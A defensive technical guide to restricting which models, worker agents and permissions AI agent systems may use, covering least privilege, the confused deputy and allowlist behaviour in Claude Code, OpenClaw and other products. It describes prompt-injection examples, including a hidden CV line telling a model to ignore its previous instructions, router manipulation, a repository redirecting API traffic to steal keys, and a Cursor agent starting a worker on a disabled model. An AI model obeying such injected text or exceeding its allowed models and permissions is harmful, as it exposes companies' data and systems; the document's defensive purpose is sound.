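# Routing and capability scoping for AI agents: restricting models, workers and permissions

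## What is being restricted, and why

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the program carries it out through a tool, and the result is added to the model's input for the next step. A tool is any operation the program can perform for the model, such as fetching a web page, running a command or sending an email. Large systems run many agents on several models at once. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, reports that Microsoft's MDASH, which looks for security flaws in software, coordinates more than 100 specialised agents across a group of frontier models.

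Software that runs AI agents has to choose which model answers each request and which kind of agent gets each task, which is called routing. It also has to decide what each agent may access, which is called capability scoping. To restrict either one, people list the acceptable choices beforehand and the software refuses everything else.

### One request, three choices

For example, a company might use agents to maintain its web shop. An employee asks them to fix the bug in the latest customer ticket and release the fix. The request goes to the *orchestrator*, the agent that splits up a task, starts other agents and collects their results.

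To plan the work, the orchestrator sends a prompt to a *gateway*, a service between the agents and the model providers that forwards requests and can check, log or change them. The company's gateway can reach 40 models. A *router*, here part of the gateway, picks one using either a fixed rule or a trained classifier that estimates how hard the request is. The gateway then forwards the prompt to the *upstream provider*, the company or server that runs the model that finally answers. The gateway may also perform a *fallback*, an automatic switch to another model, if the chosen model is unavailable or its safety filter flags the request.

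The plan in the answer begins with reading the ticket, so the orchestrator starts a *worker* to do that. A worker is an agent that another agent starts for part of a task (many products say "subagent"). The orchestrator has to name a *worker type*, a definition that fixes the worker's instructions, tools and model. The example company has three worker types. The reader reads web pages and tickets, the coder edits code and runs tests, and the deployer releases to production. Six cyber security agencies from five countries recommend a similar division of duties in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" as sample roles.

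The reader summarises the ticket, the coder writes a fix and the deployer ships it. Each runs its own loop, and every turn sends another prompt through the gateway. One bug fix can easily involve dozens of model choices that no person looks at.

The system chooses a model for every prompt, a worker type for every subtask and a set of permissions for every worker. People tend to treat these as one choice because a single file defining a worker can settle all three, but each can go wrong separately. A deployer can have exactly the right tools but, after a fallback, run on a model that nobody at the company has tested. A subtask that only requires reading can go to a deployer running on a well-tested model. A reader on the right model can have an email tool that no reader needs. Each of these outcomes comes from a permission setting or a *routing source*, which is anything that can determine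 which model, worker type or upstream provider handles a request, such as a setting, an argument, a default or a fallback rule.

### The policy as a yes-or-no test

All these restrictions fit one form. A request has five parts, and the policy turns them into a yes or a no:

**allow(who asks, worker type, model, action, resource)** = yes if the policy permits that combination, and no in every other case.

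Suppose the policy lets a release manager have the deployer worker, running on model A, release a build to the web shop. If the reader worker replaces the deployer, model B replaces model A, or the payroll system replaces the web shop, the request is denied without anyone having to foresee and forbid that substitution.

The "who asks" part still matters once the worker type is fixed, as a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners shows. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply the patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions cover the deletion and no check considers who is asking.

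A *model allowlist* is the list of models that may be used, with all others refused. A worker's *capability scope* is the set of actions and resources it may use, with any limits on arguments, time or number of uses. The *enforcement point* is the place where the system stops a request that breaks the policy, and this check has to run in software outside the model. Muruaga (2026) argues in *Bounded Agents* that a line in the prompt such as "always ask before deleting" is not an enforcement point, because the model can ignore it and an attacker's text can override it.

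Testing requests one at a time also leaves a gap that more careful lists can't close. Muruaga describes an agent that may read confidential documents and may send external email. Each action passes the test, but together they move the documents out of the company. Catching this requires a record of what the agent has already done in the session, so the five-part test is a base that some deployments will need to add to.

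### Least privilege

The reasoning behind "refuse unless permitted" is half a century old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for systems that several people share. The best known is least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their main argument was that a program with few privileges can do little harm when it fails. They added that when somebody misuses a privilege, investigators only have to examine the programs that held it. This auditing benefit carries over well to agents.

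Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, a system denies access by default and grants it only under specified conditions. They argue that a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, which users quickly report, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may never be noticed in ordinary use. This gives a company whose gateway can reach 40 models, with more arriving every month, a strong reason to list the models it accepts rather than the ones it rejects.

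The principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access. Reusing the result of an earlier check is suspect because the authority may have changed since. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a modern violation in which a company checks its customer-support agent's permissions only once, at start-up. An attacker later takes over a scheduling component that the agent relies on, and the earlier "allow" decisions still give access to the account-management functions.

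When agents start other agents, least privilege also has to apply to the authority they pass on. The rule of *attenuation* is meant to ensure this by letting an agent narrow the authority it passes to another worker but never widen it.

### The confused deputy

Least privilege limits how much authority a program has. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a different problem, in which a program uses a legitimate privilege for the wrong person. His "nearly true" story took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and named it as the file for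 the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there, found that it had permission, and let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy then considers the obvious fixes and finds that none works. The compiler could refuse to write output files in other directories, but users have good reasons to want them there. It could refuse to write to its own home directory, but somebody may have legitimate access to it. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files are sensitive too. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody added the licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", its user and its licence, and cannot specify which one it is relying on when it opens a file.

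His remedy was the *capability* in the older, technical sense, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves that whoever presents it has a right of access. The compiler holds a ticket for the statistics file, and the user hands it a ticket for the debugging file. A user without a ticket for the billing records cannot get the compiler to open them, because a file name alone no longer grants access.

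Language models have a worse form of the problem. In *prompt injection*, someone places instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's text reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. Unlike databases, models have no reliable way to keep commands and data apart. David C thinks they may never get one, and so calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

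This limits what Hardy's remedy can achieve. Tickets kept the compiler's two sources of authority apart because its programmers could specify which ticket to use for each job. An agent picks its next action from a prompt that mixes the user's words with a stranger's, so it can present a valid ticket for the stranger's purpose. The remaining option is to control which tickets the agent has. David C likewise recommends putting more effort into non-model safeguards that limit the system's actions than into keeping malicious text out. He cites a rule of thumb from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to what that party would get.

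In the example company, the rule applies most clearly to the reader. Anyone can file a ticket, and a ticket can contain an instruction to release a particular build. If one agent held all the company's tools, only the model's refusal would prevent the release. The reader has no release tool, so the instruction can at worst distort its summary. That is a smaller problem, but still a problem because the orchestrator acts on the summary.

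### What an open choice exposes

Each kind of choice left open can cause harm, either through an attack or by accident. Outsiders can manipulate the choice of model. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) added short strings of tokens to queries, which caused routers to send those queries to the more expensive model. An intermediary may be untrustworthy, and *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that a gateway holds the full text of every prompt, answer and tool call while handling them. When agents delegate work, text that takes over a weak worker can reach a stronger one through the trust between them. Excess authority increases what an injected instruction can do. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, observe that an agent asked only to summarise an email does not need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting one.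 Data can also reach the wrong provider without an attacker, when a default or a fallback sends customer records to a company that was never meant to have them.

Because of such risks, the six agencies advise organisations never to give agents "broad or unrestricted access" and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Both recommendations appear in *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of the guidance. Read strictly, the advice rules out the example company's deployer. Companies that use a deployer anyway have even more reason to give it few permissions.

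Much of the machinery for this already exists, because companies built it to save money. Model lists, gateways and logs serve cost control and security equally well. In the common router design that Shafran and colleagues study, the router computes a score for each query and sends the query to a cheap model if the score is below a threshold, or to an expensive model otherwise. The operator sets the threshold to limit the expensive model's share of queries. The router's decision depends only on the query's text, not on whether the agent behind it can release software to production, so a company that routes for cost still needs to write a security policy.

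### The size of the example policy

The example company has 12 tools. With 4 kinds of agent (the orchestrator included) and 40 models, an unrestricted system allows 4 × 40 × 12 = 1,920 combinations of agent, model and tool. The company's policy permits these:

| Agent | Models | Tools | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reader | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Coder | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Deployer | 1 | 2 | 2 |
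| **Total** | | | **19** |

Nineteen out of 1,920 is about 1%. The tools column adds up to 11, so at least one of the 12 tools isn't assigned to any agent, and the company could probably uninstall it.

The 1% measures the size of the policy, not the risk. It leaves out who asks and which resource the action touches. It also gives every combination the same weight, although a wrong release by the deployer can take the shop offline, while a wrong page fetched by the reader usually wastes a few seconds. Iyer and Babu had the same problem when they counted the risky tools visible to an agent, so they added a weighted count in which a read-only tool scores 0, a reversible change 1 and an irreversible or externally visible action 4. Such weights help, but someone has to judge each tool correctly, and some tools are hard to judge. The coder's test runner, for example, is a single tool in the table,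 but it executes whatever code the coder has just written, so it can do anything its machine allows.

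## Finding everything that can set the model

The example company allows each agent to use only one or two of 40 models. To enforce that limit, it has to find every routing source that could give an agent any other model. Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running coding agents, is a good example because Anthropic documents most of its routing sources and the order in which they apply.

The result should be an inventory with one row per source. Each row records who can write the value, its current value, and what keeps it within the allowlist. The list of sources comes from documentation, and the current values come from inspecting the machines and repositories where the agents run.

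### Precedence in a Claude Code session

A developer who starts Claude Code opens a session, and the agent in that session acts as the orchestrator. Anthropic's *Model configuration* describes how Claude Code picks the session's model. For a new session, the first of these sources that has a value wins:

1. the `/model` command, typed during the session
2. the `--model` flag, given at launch
3. the `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` environment variable
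4. the `model` field in a settings file
5. the organisation default, which an administrator on an Enterprise plan sets in a web console
6. the `ANTHROPIC_DEFAULT_MODEL` environment variable
7. the default for the type of account, or on Enterprise plans a choice saved earlier on the account

The fourth source consists of several files, and Anthropic ranks the settings in order of precedence. Managed settings, which an organisation deploys to its machines, come first. Settings passed on the command line come next, followed by the developer's personal file for the project, the file that the team commits to the repository, and the developer's own file for all projects. A committed file therefore overrides a preference that the developer saved for general use.

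Administrators cannot enforce a model through the managed `model` value, because a developer can override it by exporting `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` in the shell. Anthropic describes the managed value as "a starting default, not a lock". An administrator can make the organisation default override the `model` value in user and project files, but the launch flag and the environment variable still override that default.

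Resuming an old conversation can also set the model. A resumed session normally keeps the model it was using when Claude Code saved it, unless a flag or `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` sets one at launch. If the allowlist now excludes the saved model, Claude Code goes back to the normal order for choosing one.

A setting can also use an alias, which names one of Anthropic's model families (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus or Fable) instead of a specific version. The alias `opus` currently means Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's API and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry. On Anthropic's API it meant Opus 5 until version 2.1.280 of Claude Code, so a routine update changed the model for everyone there who had written `opus`. Each family also has an environment variable that can point its alias at a different model.

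### Workers, skills and background calls

Claude Code chooses a worker's model in a different order. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, it first checks the model argument that the orchestrator passes when starting the worker, then the `model` field in the worker's definition, then the `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBAGENT_MODEL` variable, and finally falls back to the model of the agent that started the worker.

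The argument written by the orchestrating language model at run time therefore overrides the definition, which a person may have reviewed. Claude Code limits this by accepting only an alias for this argument, so the orchestrator can choose a model family but not a specific version.

Because workers can inherit their model, one choice can affect many of them. If an Opus session starts a reviewer on Haiku, any workers the reviewer starts also run on Haiku unless something else sets their model. Typing `/model` changes the model of every inheriting worker that starts afterwards.

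An administrator can make Claude Code ignore both the argument and the definitions by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBAGENT_MODEL` and turning on `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBAGENT_MODEL_FORCE`. There are a few exceptions, such as workers that continue a copy of the parent's conversation. This approach wouldn't suit the example company, because its reader and deployer need different lists.

Skills are files of instructions for recurring tasks, and each can name its own model. Some features also call a model that the developer did not pick for the session. The `opusplan` alias uses Opus to plan and Sonnet to carry out the plan. In auto mode, a classifier model checks the agent's actions so that the developer sees fewer permission prompts.

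The classifier is easy to miss because nobody reads its output. If the allowlist excludes its usual model, Anthropic sends the classifier's requests to the session's model, or to an Opus model when the session runs on Fable. On providers other than Anthropic's own API, Claude Code picks that Opus model "without consulting the allowlist", so a model outside the list could decide which actions go ahead.

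### OpenClaw and Salesforce

OpenClaw is an open-source program for running personal and team agents. According to its current *Sub-agent tool reference*, a worker uses the model that the calling agent names when starting it. If the agent doesn't name one, the worker uses the configured default for workers. If there is no default either, the worker inherits its caller's model, unless it belongs to a different configured agent, in which case it uses that agent's model. If the model name is invalid, OpenClaw still starts the worker, but on the default model, and puts a warning in the tool result, where the calling agent will see it but a person may not.

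OpenClaw's *Models CLI* lists other models that a company could overlook after setting the main one. A "utility" model writes session titles, progress notes and activity recaps, and its calls can include excerpts of the conversation. If nobody configures it, OpenClaw uses a small model that the main provider declares, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 for Anthropic. Images, PDFs and generated media have their own model settings, and the media tools choose among providers that have working credentials.

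OpenClaw's allowlist has also moved. In May 2026 the list was the `agents.defaults.models` setting. Since version 2026.8.1 it has had its own setting, `modelPolicy.allow`, and after a company migrates, the old setting holds only aliases and per-model options. An administrator who then follows an old guide and edits the old setting restricts nothing, which is a good reason to record the product's version in each row of an inventory.

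The new list applies to the `/model` command, session overrides and the `--model` flag, while configured defaults and fallbacks work separately. Administrators should test whether it also blocks a model that an agent names when starting a worker. They should also watch for empty lists, which permit every model in OpenClaw but in Claude Code block every model that a user selects by name.

Salesforce has a simpler order of precedence for its Agentforce agents. *Configure Models in Agent Script* gives an example in which the organisation uses the Salesforce default, one agent is set to Claude Haiku 4.5, and that agent's reservation worker is set to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The reservation worker runs on Gemini, the agent's other workers run on Haiku, and every other agent in the organisation runs on the default. Some templates also use a separate classifier model to decide which worker gets a request,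 so changing that model can change which worker that is.

All three products let a worker's own setting override the organisation's default. That makes sense for developers, since whoever defines a worker usually knows what the task needs. But it means an organisation-wide default doesn't restrict which models workers can use. To restrict them, the organisation needs a list that the software checks the model against after applying the precedence rules.

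### Who can write the value

Security reviewers need to know who wrote each value that can set the model, as well as which value takes precedence. In Claude Code, administrators write the managed settings and the organisation default. Users type commands, pass flags, set variables in their own shell and edit their own settings. The agent writes the argument it passes when starting a worker. Repository files include the committed settings, worker definitions and skills, and in a cloned project a stranger may have written all of them.

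Agents and repository files should be able to select models from the allowlist but not add to it. An agent composes its model argument from a prompt that may contain a stranger's text. For example, a ticket could include a hidden instruction to start the deployer on a weaker model, which might be easier to manipulate. Anyone with commit access can change repository files, and a developer who clones a project accepts its files before reading most of them. Users, by contrast, can ask an administrator to add a model, and the administrator can ask why they need it.

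Letting agents and repositories choose among approved models preserves most of the benefits of free choice. An orchestrator can save money by sending simple lookups to a cheap model, and teams can keep worker definitions next to the code they serve, as they like to do. A stricter company could forbid any choice of model, but it would lose these benefits.

Claude Code largely follows the rule when an administrator puts the allowlist, a setting called `availableModels`, in managed settings. The list then covers worker definitions, arguments and skills, and no other settings file can extend it. Without a managed list, Claude Code merges the lists from the user, project and local settings files, so a repository can add a model to the developer's own list. Before version 2.1.175, those files could also extend the managed list.

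The inventory should record everyone who could write a value, not only who did. Claude Code watches the folders that hold worker definitions and applies edits within seconds, without a restart. The example company's coder edits files in the repository, so any definition it can edit counts as agent-written. A definition in the repository can also replace a built-in worker. For example, one named `Explore` replaces Claude Code's own search worker and sets its own model. These files can also set a worker's permissions, which matters when restricting the workers an agent may start.

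### The Default option

Software vendors are a fifth kind of author. They decide which model an alias refers to, which model an account starts on and which models the built-in workers use. Nobody at the company wrote these values, so a search of the company's own files won't find them.

Claude Code's allowlist restricts models that people select by name, so it doesn't cover the model menu's Default entry. If a company lists only Sonnet and Haiku, a developer who picks Default can still get Opus 5.5, the current default for most accounts. Anthropic added a separate setting in version 2.1.175 to prevent this, `enforceAvailableModels`, which administrators have to switch on. Default then becomes the first available model on the list whenever the usual default isn't on it.

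The gap also affected people who never opened the menu. If a launch flag names an unlisted model, Claude Code starts the session on the default model instead, and without the extra setting, that default could also be unlisted.

An update can open the gap in a company that didn't have it before. Version 2.1.280, for example, changed the default for Team Standard accounts from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5.5, which is not allowed by a list containing only Sonnet and Haiku. The extra setting can also fail. If no entry on the list leads to an available model, Claude Code skips enforcement and shows a warning only in debug mode. Keeping at least one model on the list that is certain to be available prevents this.

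### Built-in workers

A vendor's worker can come with its own model. Anudorannador describes a case in *Subagent Model Out of Allow List*, a complaint on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents. The user was running a Cursor build from 27 June 2026 with GLM 5.2 as the main model, and the agent started a worker on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the user had switched off. This happened once, and when the user deliberately asked for workers on switched-off models, every attempt failed.

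The user couldn't reproduce the incident, which would make it weak evidence on its own, but a reply in the thread explains the mechanism. Some of Cursor's built-in workers have their own default model, and the one that operates a browser uses Sonnet 4.5. Switching a model off in what the user called an "allow list" only hides it from the user's menu, and a real allowlist requires the Enterprise plan. Part of the task went to a model from a different developer than the one the user had picked.

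The reply suggests adding a rule that tells the agent to name GLM 5.2 whenever it starts a worker. That rule is text for a model to follow, so it isn't an enforcement point in Muruaga's sense. The reply also warns that some workers, including the browser worker, may not start on certain models.

Claude Code has similar workers. Anthropic assigns Haiku to the worker that answers questions about the product and Sonnet to the one that sets up the status line. The search worker, Explore, normally inherits its parent's model, but in many Fable sessions it uses Opus instead. The reliable way to find such cases is to start every available worker type once and check which model it uses. Claude Code's `/tasks` command shows each running worker's model.

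### The address of the API

A project file can also change which company receives the prompt. Project settings files can set environment variables, including `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, which overrides the API address so that Claude Code can send its requests through a gateway. In *Caught in the Hook*, the security researchers Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) found that a repository could use this variable to send a developer's requests to an attacker's server.

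They pointed the variable at their own proxy and watched the traffic. Claude Code sent several requests before they could answer the dialog asking whether they trusted the folder, so a developer only had to clone the repository and start the program to trigger them. The requests appeared to include file names and recent commit messages, and each one carried the full API key in plain text.

The stolen key could expose more than one person's work, because keys in the same Anthropic workspace share access to its stored files. The API blocked the researchers from downloading a file they had uploaded, so they used a key to have Claude make a copy, which they could download.

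Donenfeld and Vanunu reported the problem on 28 October 2025, Anthropic fixed it on 28 December, and Check Point, the researchers' employer, published the details on 25 February 2026. The vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), lists versions before 2.0.65 as affected. Claude Code now waits for the developer to trust the folder before it sends any request. As Donenfeld and Vanunu describe it, the fix delays requests but does not change who may set the address, so a developer who trusts a folder too quickly may still accept the address it sets. An administrator can reduce the risk by setting the variable in managed settings, which override its value in user and project settings.

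The address requests are sent to belongs in the inventory because whoever runs the server there can answer with any model, while the request still carries an approved model's name and passes the allowlist. Anthropic notes that the variable changes where requests go and not which model answers, but this is true only if the server's operator uses the model named in the request.

### The example company's inventory

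Suppose the example company runs its agents on Claude Code and sends all requests through its gateway. Its first inventory might look like this:

| Source | Who can write it | What the company found | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command, flag and `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` | User | Developers pick any model the gateway offers | Put an allowlist in managed settings |
| `model` in settings files | Administrator, user, repository | The shop's repository names an old model | Deleted the entry and set a managed value |
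| Organisation default | Administrator | None, since it doesn't reach gateway sessions | Nothing |
| Default option | Vendor | Leads to an unlisted model | Switched on `enforceAvailableModels` |
| Aliases | Vendor, user, administrator | The coder's definition says `sonnet` | Wrote the full version name |
| Worker definitions | Repository, coder | The coder can edit all three | Moved them to managed settings |
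| Argument at start | Orchestrator | Sometimes asks for Haiku for the deployer | Still open |
| Built-in workers | Vendor | One runs on an unlisted model | Blocked that worker type |
| Skills | Repository, coder | The release skill names `opus` | Removed the field |
| Resumed sessions | User | Some predate the policy | Covered by the managed allowlist |
| Auto-mode classifier | Vendor, user | Auto mode is off | Left it off |
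| API address | Administrator, user, repository | Each developer sets it by hand | Set it in managed settings |
| Gateway's router and fallbacks | Administrator | Can choose any of the 40 models | Still open |

The orchestrator can still use the argument to start the deployer on one of the reader's models, because `availableModels` is one list for the whole session and has to include those models. The gateway can also still send a request to a different model, because Claude Code checks the model name before the request leaves the developer's machine.

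## Writing the model allowlist

After finishing its inventory, the example company must decide which of the gateway's 40 models to allow. The safest method is to start with an empty list and add a model only after someone has checked it.

Many products start from a full list instead. According to *AI Gateway Model Allowlist*, from the hosting company Vercel, the list in Vercel's gateway starts with every available model when a team turns it on, so that existing traffic keeps working. The team then removes what it doesn't want, and models added to the gateway later stay off until a team owner enables them. The default for GitHub's model catalogue is wider and admits models from all current and future publishers, according to GitHub's *Managing your team's model usage*. Both defaults keep a company's software from breaking on the first day, but they approve models that nobody has examined.

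### What to check before listing a model

Agents read text written by strangers, so a model's resistance to prompt injection matters most. The company should know how often injections succeed against the exact version it plans to list, based on tests with tools like the ones the worker will have. A model that ignores hidden instructions in a chat may still follow them in a tool's output.

Where data is stored and for how long depends on the provider as well as the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude models through their own clouds, so approving a Claude model doesn't determine where prompts are sent. Vercel keeps one list of models and another of the providers that may serve them, and a request has to pass both. Retention rules can exclude a model completely. Anthropic says that organisations can't use its Fable models in Claude Code if they have a zero data retention agreement,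 under which the provider doesn't store prompts and answers once it has responded.

Whoever writes the allowlist should decide in advance which prices are acceptable, because workers usually run unattended. On some plans, Fable usage costs extra credits. In an interactive session, Claude Code can ask the developer to approve the charge, but in non-interactive mode it bills the credits without asking. A short list also limits what an attacker can gain by manipulating a router, as Shafran and colleagues did. If the router has to choose from the list, a string added to a query can at most send that query to the most expensive model on the list.

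The company should also find out how long a version will stay available and what happens when it is retired. Claude Code warns when a requested model has a retirement date, or when it automatically replaces the model with a newer version. In non-interactive mode, the warning appears only with plain text output. Automated jobs often request JSON instead, and must then check the `modelUsage` field of the result to see which model ran.

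### Whether the company may use the supplier

A supplier's legal standing can change while its models stay the same, as Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War shows. The dispute began over a contract, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic refused to let the Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 the Secretary of War publicly instructed the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a status that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts. The Department notified Anthropic on 4 March that the designation was effective immediately. It was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On 6 March the Department's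 chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was unlawful retaliation, as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's supporting record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November,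 when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to it.

The ban was fairly narrow. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explains that after the April ruling, military contractors could still do business with Anthropic and had to avoid Claude only in work for the Department on systems the law covers. A contractor could therefore use a Claude model to maintain its web shop but be forbidden to use it on a defence project.

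A list of only model names can't show that difference. Each entry should also record the supplier, the work the model is approved for and the person who tracks the supplier's legal position. Companies with government customers also need a tested replacement from a different supplier. The 180 days ended on 2 September, about three weeks before the appeals court ruled, so a contractor that waited for the ruling before testing another model would have started too late.

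### How an entry matches a model

An entry in Claude Code's `availableModels` list can name a model family (`sonnet`), a version (`claude-sonnet-4-5`) or a full dated identifier (`claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`). By default, a version entry also matches any identifier that extends it with another segment, so `claude-fable-5` admits both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, while `claude-fable-5-1` admits only Fable 5.1. An administrator who lists `claude-fable-5` after testing only Fable 5 therefore also approves Fable 5.1, which may not have been released at the time.

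Entries also affect each other. The list `["sonnet"]` permits every Sonnet model, but adding `claude-sonnet-4-5` to it overrides the general entry, and developers lose access to every Sonnet model except 4.5.

### Automatic updates or pinned versions

Under prefix matching, a company approves some future releases without reviewing them. An entry for `claude-opus-5` began to admit Opus 5.5 as soon as Claude Code supported it. The advantages are that newer versions are usually more capable, nobody has to maintain the list, and the company never has to replace a retired model in a hurry.

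The disadvantage is that the company's agents may no longer be using the model it tested. A new version can resist one kind of injection better and another kind worse, or call tools in a different order. Such changes do little harm if a worker only reads. For a worker that releases software, pinning the version is worth the upkeep, provided that somebody tests the successor before the pinned version is retired. Otherwise, the company may face the same unexpected changes on the retirement date.

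Claude Code gained two settings for this in version 2.1.283. With `availableModelsMatch` set to `"exact"`, a version entry permits only the version it names. The other setting, `deniedModels`, blocks particular models even if the allowlist permits them. Anthropic's *Settings reference* defines how each reads a name, and the two differ:

| Entry | In the allowlist, by prefix | In the allowlist, exact | In the deny list |
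|---|---|---|---|
| `opus` | Permits every Opus model | Permits every Opus model | Blocks every Opus model |
| `claude-opus-5` | Permits Opus 5 and 5.5 | Permits Opus 5 only | Blocks Opus 5 and 5.5 |
| `claude-opus-5-5` | Permits Opus 5.5 | Permits Opus 5.5 only | Blocks Opus 5.5 |
| `claude-opus-5-0` | – | – | Blocks Opus 5 only |

Exact matching doesn't limit which versions a family name allows, so a list can pin versions for riskier workers and still allow new versions of one family automatically. Switching to exact matching has no effect on a family until its name is replaced with specific versions.

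A deny list is a poor substitute for an allowlist, for the reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave. It permits any release that nobody thought to block. A deny list is still useful for a specific problem. If a company allows the Opus family and then finds a fault in one version, the administrator can block that version with one line and leave the rest of the policy alone.

Both settings work only in managed settings, and both also restrict the menu's Default option. If a deny entry blocks the usual default and the company hasn't turned on `enforceAvailableModels`, Claude Code tries the newest permitted version of the same family, then Sonnet, then Haiku, then the first permitted model on the allowlist. If it finds none of these, the session doesn't start. Versions of Claude Code before 2.1.283 silently ignore both settings, but administrators can set `requiredMinimumVersion` to stop those versions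 from starting.

### What an empty list means

According to the *Model policy* of Mastra, a framework for building agents, every registered model is available when the `allowed` list is empty or missing. In Claude Code, a missing list also permits every model, but an empty one blocks every model that a user selects by name.

This difference matters most when a program writes the list. Suppose a script copies approved models from a database into a configuration file every night, and one night the query returns nothing. Mastra and OpenClaw both treat the empty list as permission, so agents can use any model and everything appears to work. On Claude Code, the failure is much easier to discover because developers can't select any model by name.

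An empty list in Claude Code still lets developers run whatever model the vendor has made the default, because the Default option keeps working and `enforceAvailableModels` has no effect without at least one entry. A script that writes either kind of list should stop with an error if the result is empty.

A missing field can have a similar effect in Mastra. An entry normally names a provider and a model. An entry with only the provider allows every model from that provider, so forgetting the model field when approving one OpenAI model approves all of them.

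### Combining several lists

A company may have one list for the whole organisation, another for each role that people hold, and another for each worker type. The models that a person's worker may use are then:

**effective set = organisation ∩ (role 1 ∪ role 2 ∪ …) ∩ worker type**

The symbol ∩ keeps the models on both sides, and ∪ keeps those on either side. To be allowed, a model has to be on the organisation's list, the list for at least one of the person's roles, and the worker type's list.

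Anthropic combines its own lists in this way. *Manage model access for your organization* calls the organisation's setting "the ceiling", and a role can't grant a model that this setting excludes. Someone with several roles can use any model that at least one of them grants. Claude Code then applies `availableModels`, which can only remove models. This list replaces the worker type's list in the formula, but a single list covers all the workers in a session.

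Suppose a developer called Mira works under these lists:

- **Organisation** = {Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1}
- **Developer role** = {Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5}
- **Analyst role** = {Haiku 5.5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1}
- **Coder** = {Sonnet 5, Opus 5}
- **Deployer** = {Opus 5}

With only the developer role, Mira can run the coder on Sonnet 5. The developer role doesn't include Opus 5, so the deployer's effective set is empty and Mira can't run a deployer.

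An administrator then gives Mira the analyst role to help with a quarterly report. Mira's two roles together cover all four models. The coder can now run on Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The deployer can run on Opus 5, which removes the only thing preventing Mira from releasing to production. Fable 5.1 remains unavailable to both workers because it is on neither worker's list.

Intersecting the roles instead would avoid this, but it would leave Mira with only Haiku 5.5, and people who work in several teams would often have too little access to do their jobs. The union is the better rule as long as nobody relies on model access to control releases, which the "who asks" part of the five-part test is meant to do.

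Adding a role also can't restrict anyone's access. If an administrator gives a contractor a "limited" role but leaves the developer role in place, the contractor keeps every model the developer role grants. In Anthropic's system, the role lists apply only to members with custom roles. Ordinary users, administrators and owners get everything the organisation has enabled, so moving someone from a custom role to the User role can widen their access.

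Anthropic's controls have two more exceptions. Nobody can disable Haiku models for the organisation or for a role, so a company that wants to exclude them from Claude Code has to use `availableModels` or `deniedModels`. Organisation and role restrictions also don't apply to service keys that belong to the organisation rather than a person, so an agent that runs overnight on such a key has only its last list to limit it.

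### Refusing or substituting

When a request names a model that isn't on the list, the software can refuse it, run it on a listed model and report the change, or do the same without reporting it. Vercel's gateway refuses, with an error that names the model and tells team owners where to enable it. Claude Code does all three, depending on where the name came from:

| Where the unlisted name appears | What Claude Code does |
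|---|---|
| `/model` command | Refuses and keeps the current model |
| Launch flag, `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` or `model` setting | Starts on the default model, with a warning |
| Worker's definition or start argument | Runs the worker on another model, with a warning in interactive sessions |
| Teammate (an agent in a team of parallel sessions) | Runs it on another model and doesn't report it |
| Target of a fallback after a safety filter flags a request | Refuses the request |

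On Anthropic's own API, if someone asks for `opus` and the allowlist excludes the newest Opus, Claude Code uses the newest Opus that the list permits and shows a notice. This substitution is usually harmless because the person asked for a model family and got a tested model from that family.

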